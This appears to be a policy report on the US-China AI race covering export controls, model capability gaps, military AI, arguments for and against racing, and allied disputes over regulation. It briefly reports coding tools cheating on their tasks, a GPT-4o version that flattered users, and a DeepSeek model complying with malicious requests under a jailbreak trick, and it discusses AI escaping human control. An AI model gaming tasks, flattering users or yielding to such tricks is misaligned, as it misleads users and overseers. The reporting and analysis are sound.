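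On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model, at a much lower price. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and estimated that the final run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call".

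Some commentators concluded from R1 that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei argued that the controls mattered more than ever, because costs had already been falling at about this rate and China would still need millions of chips to keep up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money. R1 is poor evidence about whether the stricter rules of 2023 worked, since Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China before then.

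R1 changed what each government thought possible. Xi included Liang in a meeting with leading business people that February, and in April he urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, to make China self-reliant in AI chips and software. American officials began to worry about whose models other countries would use, so the July 2025 AI Action Plan backed American open-weight models and the export of complete packages of American chips and software. It also promised faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and better tracking of where exported chips ended up. Three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China published its own global plan.

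### Looser controls, then tighter ones

Trump's officials disagreed about whether selling American chips to China would make it more or less dangerous. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications for such chips.

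Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in other countries, without importing anything. According to Tolomia (2026), BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. The reminder left unclear whether this requirement applied to a Malaysian data centre that owned its chips and rented them to a Chinese customer.

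Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained R1's underlying model would have scored almost three times the threshold, while the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the rule by spreading its work among them. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales to five countries through which chips might reach China, including Malaysia and Singapore.

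Domestic politics helped produce the rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure after accounts that it had ignored smuggling. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and described it as covering "super intelligence" chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House committee's Republican chairman welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". Trump was leaving to meet Xi at the time. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), the spokesman called the rule economic coercion.

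### What the controls have done

The controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to get large amounts of computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15 per cent, though their data covered only a fraction of all AI supercomputers. Spending explains part of the difference. According to figures in Chan's 2026 testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest about $18 billion a year in AI, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026.

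Chan thinks the controls slowed China in the short run and may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. By 2025 Chinese chips had about 41 per cent, and Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and without ASML's best machines Chinese factories produce many defective ones. China set the goal of leading in semiconductors in 2014, so the controls cannot be the only reason its industry has grown. But they made the goal more urgent, much as the American law of 1946 strengthened the British case for building a bomb.

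Chinese developers have also found ways to use less computing power. They use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely. Some have relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but points to published Chinese research as evidence of real innovation.

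### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

Other figures make the race look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford University report that put the performance gap at 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. CAISI's results suggest how Chinese models can be a long time behind American ones even when their scores are only slightly lower.

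| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Finding security flaws (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The models look nearly equal on the first two tests because both get almost everything right. The puzzles and the software tasks were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. When CAISI combined its results, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. But on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI, as an American agency, also has an interest in the outcome, but it committed to its tests before it saw any results.

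In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker than the newest leading models at cyberattack tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between American and Chinese models could reach nine months because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The gap seems to narrow when a strong Chinese model comes out and widen again when American companies respond. These comparisons cover only released models, so they don't show how advanced either country's unreleased models are.

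### Whether both countries are in the same race

The Chinese government probably isn't racing to AGI, in the sense of making decisions about AI mainly to get there first. Chan says its goal is to use AI throughout the economy. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state investment fund. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts 2,027,200 factory robots at work in China in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. China has about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person.

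Some of China's leading companies do want AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and that the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", which could mean little more than a good chatbot, so it is unclear which the leaders meant.

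A government that cares little about AGI and one that does not yet have the means to pursue it would both favour cheap models and practical uses. China's response to offers of chips is therefore some of the most useful evidence for telling the two apart. In 2025, after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected the winner to dominate everyone else, would probably have taken every chip it could get. This suggests that Beijing put independence from American suppliers first, although it was giving up only a weak chip. After the much stronger H200 became available, China let some of its largest internet companies buy it, Reuters reported in January 2026.

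The evidence could also go out of date if American models began to transform warfare or research and Chinese leaders changed their minds. A secret programme would be hard to see from outside. American policy, like China's, has several aims. Much of the 2025 Action Plan covers exports, electricity and adoption, which have more in common with Chinese policy than talk of a single race suggests. The danger is that one side will mistake the other's industrial policy for a race to superintelligence and start racing itself, giving the other a good reason to do the same.

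### How Chinese developers treat safety

Chinese developers face stricter rules than American ones on their models' output. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. The assessment puts heavy weight on political content, so a model that passes may still help someone attack a power grid.

Most Chinese companies do less about dangers of that kind than the leading American ones. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and protect them from theft. Few have published safety frameworks like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards,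 compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

There are signs of improvement. China's national framework on AI risks has covered loss of human control since its first version in September 2024, and a revision a year later gave the danger more weight. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, might resist such tricks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. CAISI also judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

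Competition is only part of the explanation. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which leaves little money for safety teams, and DeepSeek releases its weights partly to attract users and recruits. A company that is months behind the leaders also has some reason to think its models add little to the danger from existing ones.

### Military AI and the speed of decisions

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, radar and other data and suggest targets. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The program reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. The air force is also testing uncrewed jets that would fly alongside its fighters.

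China's army has made "intelligentised" warfare a central aim since at least 2019. At a parade in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco has shown a support vehicle that drives itself using DeepSeek's software. Parades and trade shows are weak evidence of how such systems would perform in a war, and Chinese forces have had no recent chance to test them in combat.

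The United States and China each have reason to hand military decisions to machines because the other might. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 40 kilometres in about 25 seconds, hardly enough time for an officer to check a warning and order a reply. A side that lets its machines fire without human approval can shoot first, but it loses that advantage if the other side does the same, and people on both sides then have less time to catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess a computer warning of five approaching American missiles, and he correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

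Both countries' policies leave room for delegating military decisions to AI. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot. China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few armies would want them. Among other conditions, they must be impossible to stop once launched. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told American forces that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers intend.

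Both governments have set a firmer limit on AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control that decision. Neither country gave up anything it wanted, since no leader is eager to hand over the power to start a nuclear war. The Lima statement has no means of verification. It also does not cover AI that detects launches or assesses threats, so a president in full control of the decision could still base it on a machine's error.

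### China as an argument in Washington

American companies have for years cited competition with China when seeking favorable policies from their own government. When Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as an answer to a question about breaking up Facebook. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sat on the commission that called for much more government spending on AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the government for relief from state AI laws and for protection of its right to train on copyrighted work, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not.

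Companies also cite competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has cited it in calling for tighter chip controls, which would not reduce Anthropic's sales. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has cited it in asking for looser controls, arguing that Chinese customers will otherwise turn to Huawei. A general appeal to beating China does not show which policy is better. One commentator in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) read American companies' lobbying against open-weight models as a sign that they feared Chinese competition. Restrictions on those models would also remove some of the companies' cheapest competitors.

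The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that talk of competition with China helps technology companies escape regulation and makes cooperation unthinkable. This is probably too simple, because Chinese companies compete with American ones for customers, China's army wants better AI, and many officials who worry about this have no commercial interest in it. But sincere people can exaggerate a threat when evidence is limited and they have something to gain, as the US Air Force did with the missile gap. Governments now rely on AI companies for much of their expertise on AI.

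China is a real rival, but not every proposed response is useful, and American officials would have to ask how much a given rule would change the gap between the two countries. A safety test that delays a release by a month costs the company some sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next model, so the effect on a seven-month technical lead may be small. Losing access to chips or electricity would matter much more. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American developers were warning that they could not get enough power for their data centres.

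## The debate over whether to race, 2014 to 2026

Supporters of racing do not have to believe that a race is safe, only that losing it would be worse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that the first project to build such a system might gain a decisive advantage. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies had to be the ones who got it. His case, much of which Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares, has four premises:

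- Whoever first builds superintelligence, or AGI that soon leads to it, gains a decisive advantage.
- China will not hold back, whatever the United States does.
- A lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe.
- Some winners would be much worse for the world than others.

Only the last premise is about values. A government could accept the other three and want to win just for its own security, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out to refute this version of the argument. They also mention a separate argument, that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone these benefits. This is a reason to go fast, but it gives little reason for a particular country to win, because it matters little to patients which country finds a cure.

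The Trump administration agrees that the United States must win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his officials have let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei likens such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He wants to reach a dangerous technology before China does, whereas the administration often seems to mean winning market share.

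### Whether the winner would dominate

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to act like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

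Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on superintelligence being able to disarm a nuclear power before it fired. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy had.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. A country that grew enormously rich from AI would still face the threat of nuclear attack.

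An attacker would have to destroy or disable every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb before any of them could be used, through thousands of steps that it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender has simpler remedies, such as building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing its moves by tossing coins, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information it has no way of getting. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country and leave them there. Fearon accepts that some of these responses would create new dangers, and that AI could help an army seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons. His argument therefore gives little reassurance about Taiwan.

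Amodei is not persuaded by the nuclear objection. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear systems or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

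Fearon and Amodei could both be right, because Fearon considers an attacker, who needs to be almost certain that a first strike would work, and Amodei considers a defender, who wants to be almost certain that it would fail. General Groves applied the defender's standard to the German bomb, and under that standard evidence hardly ever justifies slowing down. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about Fearon's reluctance to speculate about superintelligence, arguing that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable.

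A lead could also disappear through theft. In the same collection, Brundage cites RAND research which found that leading AI companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers. Aschenbrenner shared this worry and thought that, without much better security, China would steal the key methods or the finished model. In that case, the United States would have paid for the race and taken the risks on behalf of both countries. Unusually for this debate, people on both sides want companies to protect their models much better.

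### Whether some winners would be worse

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who would carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refused. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines and use AI to detect disloyalty, which would make coups and uprisings almost impossible. He says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that lets people correct mistakes. A permanent dictatorship of any ideology would prevent them from doing so.

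Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of this kind, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a large surveillance system. He ranks democracies that are strong in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth. AI tools need few people to run them, so a democratic government might be able to bypass the officials and courts that now restrain it. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence but to ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright.

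Rendall and colleagues accept that lasting totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, but reply that an American monopoly could give a dictator inside the United States the same power. Fearon goes further, writing that if superintelligence conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing for it would make little sense.

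Some winners could still be worse than others. Courts, elections and a free press offer some protection in the United States, while China's government faces far weaker checks. But a supporter of racing has to compare a Chinese monopoly with a realistic American one, including the chance that these safeguards fail. Who wins also matters only if someone keeps control of the AI, because otherwise people in both countries suffer the same disaster.

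### Whether the rival would stop

Aschenbrenner did not say that China was racing to AGI in 2024. He predicted that it would start once its leaders understood what was at stake, and that it could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American methods. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and that he saw no way to enforce an agreement. (By September he was publicly backing a slowdown.)

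Aschenbrenner also gives a more careful argument that a treaty would fail. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads. If one side cheated and built a few hundred more, it could not overpower the other. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, since the first side to build some secretly would have a huge advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason, because a few months of secret work might be enough to win.

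The argument is sound if his first premise is true. But if Fearon is right that a country with superintelligence still could not safely attack a nuclear power, a country would gain much less by cheating, and a treaty would be easier to keep. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore weaken two of his premises. Rendall and colleagues do give Aschenbrenner some support, because they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any long-term ban hard to enforce.

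Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They deny that the United States faces such an opponent, because each country's actions affect the other's decisions. An openly declared American sprint could push China, which has so far put practical uses first, into a sprint of its own, making Aschenbrenner's forecast self-fulfilling.

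Talk of a race might have the same effect. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued that describing AI development as a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it makes each side expect the worst of the other, discourages discussion between them and makes caution look like weakness. They wanted governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

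Ó hÉigeartaigh later made the stronger claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating.

"Almost entirely" is probably too strong if it covers Chinese companies as well as the government, since the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are aiming for AGI or beyond. Changing the language would also do little about the incentives, because two governments that each believed AI could give them a decisive advantage would have reason to hurry even if neither used the word "race". The critique is strongest against officials who talk about a race with little evidence that the other side is in one.

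### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Aschenbrenner thinks a close race would be extremely dangerous. If the United States leads by two months, he expects it to rush through the development of superintelligence without pausing. With a two-year lead, it could use part of that time to pause for perhaps six months at a critical point or to move computing power into safety research. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted safety rules.

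Amodei has a similar plan. Democracies would deny China chips and the machines for making them, then use the resulting delay to build AI more carefully, with laws to restrain competition among their own companies. In June he also proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and coordinate safety rules while shutting out their adversaries (Amodei). Less democratic countries could join later if they met its standards.

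The 2013 race model supports the basic idea, because a team further ahead can take more precautions without falling behind. But estimates of the American lead in 2026 were mostly around seven or eight months, and Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of that. The United States would first have to widen its lead, and doing so by going faster would mean taking more risk now in the hope of taking less later. Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem by slowing China down, but Stafford and colleagues found in their model that a hostile country that is falling behind may gamble on an unsafe system.

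Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use any of its lead to work on safety. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. American history partly supports them, because officials did not slow down when they learned they were ahead of Germany and, later, of the Soviet Union.

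There is already some evidence that competition makes companies less cautious. Companies say that they test models faster now because they have become better at it. Brundage replies that if this were the whole explanation, they would also be fixing more of the known or easily found problems before release. Yet in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and coding tools from several companies were cheating on their tasks.

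The best defense of racing is that safety researchers need advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two versions of this argument. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, so researchers have to study strong ones, and sufficiently capable models could do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. But this argument supports building advanced models more than it supports building them quickly, since a longer wait between models would give researchers more time to study each one.

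People who disagree about whether to race often disagree first about how likely AI is to escape human control. Amodei thinks there is a real chance of this but rejects the view that the way developers train AI makes it inevitable or even probable. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses no risk at all.

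The risk from racing does not depend only on this question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list a dictator's misuse of obedient AI, a war to stop a rival, a series of smaller shocks that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines as people rely on them more. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the rest.

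### Whether speed could bring stability

Because of the danger of war, Kreps favours a faster, more open race, which would shorten the period of confusion about rivals' progress. Once AGI arrives, she expects it to be a "cognitive infrastructure" that could forecast for leaders how an enemy was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions (Kreps and colleagues). Rival governments would keep their own systems but agree on common ways to run and test such forecasts.

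Her argument depends on timing, because she expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long and uncertain period to shorten. In the same collection, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of that period would be left to shorten, and governments would have hardly any time to set up the shared forecasts.

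Kreps acknowledges that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may lose out. She hopes that public test results, records of computing use and the electricity consumption of data centres would reveal enough without exposing trade secrets. Those measures could reduce confusion whether AI development is fast or slow, so it is hard to see why a country that adopted them would also need to hurry.

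Brundage worries that fast-moving AI could start a war. Automated defences on both sides might react to each other and escalate before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs helped cause the American stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. Governments could also attack for fear that a rival's next AI system would make their own nuclear weapons useless.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

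If whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, their rivals have a strong reason to stop them. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this could be a basis for stability. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under their theory, any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect others to sabotage it, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They thought the threat of sabotage already existed and that governments should make it clearer and safer, for instance by building large data centres far from cities.

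Their proposal accepts that AI could give a country a decisive advantage, but uses this to argue against racing. A country has less reason to race if it expects its rivals to stop it when it gets close. They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that without deterrence officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure that the threat would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. But by the time the AI's improvement was visible, it might be too late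 for sabotage.

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since everyone would know if a city had been destroyed. But AI improves by degrees, so governments would have to agree on how much progress justified an attack, and neither side could easily see how far the other had got. Karl Mueller, in his essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that a country can threaten to retaliate against sabotage only if it can tell who did it, and that covert attacks are often hard to trace.

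Deterrence through mutual sabotage also conflicts with the shared demand for better security. It works only while each side can get into the other's systems, and defences that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs. A country might even see a rival's improved security as preparation for a sprint.

### When racing would be worth the risk

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a country's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and its rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, and the race carries a risk of disaster r. If it yields, its rival wins and the risk is 10 per cent. The average payoffs are then

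racing: (1 − r)(1 − e/2)

yielding: 0.9(1 − e)

At an enmity of 0.5, yielding is worth 0.45, so racing is better if r is below 0.40. At an enmity of 0.1, yielding is worth 0.81, and racing is better only if r is below about 0.15. The last column of the table shows the results if the rival is careless and yielding leaves a 30 per cent risk.

| Enmity | Highest risk worth taking against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
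|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 87% |

Anyone who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage and fears the rival's government will have a high value of e. Someone with an enmity of 0.9 would accept an 84 per cent chance of disaster to avoid certain defeat. Fearon's argument lowers e, because losing the race would no longer mean being at the winner's mercy. A long lead would lower r if the winner used it to improve safety. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore still disagree about racing because they have different views of what defeat would be like.

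The two countries can also both hold back. If they do so and keep their even odds, each gets (1 − h)(1 − e/2), where h is the risk of disaster under joint restraint. This is better than a race whenever h is less than r, the risk from racing, however much they dislike each other. With an enmity of 0.5, a 30 per cent risk from racing and a 10 per cent risk from joint restraint, yielding is worth 0.45, racing 0.525 and joint restraint 0.675. Aschenbrenner mostly compares racing with yielding, while his critics compare it with joint restraint.

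A promise alone might not be enough to stop both countries from racing. Suppose a country that raced secretly while its rival held back would win 80 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster would rise only to 20 per cent. It would get 0.72 by cheating, more than the 0.675 from keeping its word. The country that held back would get 0.48, less than if both had raced, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one country racing alone raised the risk to 30 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.63, and the two would be in an assurance game. An agreement with inspections could help in the first case by making secret racing less likely to succeed. At a 20 per cent risk, cheating becomes worse than keeping the agreement once the cheat's chance of winning falls below about 69 per cent.

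## Disputes over values among allies, 2018 to 2026

Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would work best if its members wanted roughly the same things from AI. They agree on much, and none of them wants the Chinese government to dominate the technology. But since 2018 the United States and its allies have disagreed over how strictly to regulate AI, what content online platforms should remove, who may collect personal data, and whether machines may be used to kill without a human making the decision.

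A value dispute is a disagreement about what people should use a technology for or what limits they should place on it. It can intensify a race between allies by making an ally's success less welcome. For example, a government that expects an ally to use AI for mass surveillance has more reason to care which of them leads. A value dispute can also block common rules that would give each country grounds to expect care from the others. Finally, a government may fear depending on an ally's technology, because the supplier might build its own values into the product or cut off a customer who rejects them. That government may then start its own programme, which adds a competitor.

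In the 2013 race model, these effects multiply. Suppose teams know nothing about anyone's capability and µ is 1. With four allied projects and an enmity of 0.25, the probability of disaster is zero. If a quarrel raises enmity to 0.4, the probability rises to 37.5 per cent. If the quarrel also drives a fifth ally to start a project, the probability rises to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a real quarrel raises enmity.

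### Telling values from interests

Governments tend to present their interests as principles, so it helps to ask whether a dispute would remain if no domestic firm gained from it. If a government applies the rule it defends to its own companies at some cost, or takes the same position where its companies have no stake, that is evidence that it holds the value. If it objects to another country's rule while enforcing the same rule at home, commercial interest is the more likely explanation.

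The test can separate values from profit, but it is poor at separating values from power, because a government may want control over a technology even if its companies would earn nothing from it. Failing the test also does not prove hypocrisy, since a sincere belief can be profitable.

### The Paris summit

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. It also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit.

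France asked the governments to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In the text published by Canada's Prime Minister, the signatories promise to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also want to avoid market concentration, help poorer countries get access to AI and study how much energy it uses. Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories included China and close American allies such as Japan, Canada and Germany.

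Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly help the companies already ahead. He wanted the United States to be other countries' "partner of choice", and he wanted the most powerful systems to run on American chips. He also said that "America cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, as some were reportedly considering.

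The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity put them off. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. The statement's critics included some who wanted less regulation and some who wanted more, such as the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague.

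The statement was not binding and hardly any company stood to gain or lose from it, so the American refusal looks like a real dispute over values. Britain's motives are harder to judge. The government denied following the United States, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but Trump was imposing tariffs on steel that week and British ministers wanted to stay on good terms with him. A British AI trade body welcomed the decision partly because it would preserve chances to work with American partners.

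The quarrel also made Europe and the United States seem further apart than they were. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that he too favoured cutting red tape, though DW reports that he still thought regulation necessary for trustworthy AI. France announced €109 billion of investment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, spoke after Vance had left and said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

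The result of the test is clearer for Europe's AI Act. The Act applies to European companies too, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A law that so many domestic firms oppose is unlikely to be a disguised subsidy for them. Still, the European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law also positions Europe "to play a leading role globally", so officials expected some advantage from it.

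The Trump administration has opposed AI laws passed by American states as well as foreign ones. This is consistent with a sincere belief that regulation does more harm than good, but also with a wish to help American companies, since the same companies would benefit from weaker rules in California and in Europe.

### Whether competition weakened the AI Act

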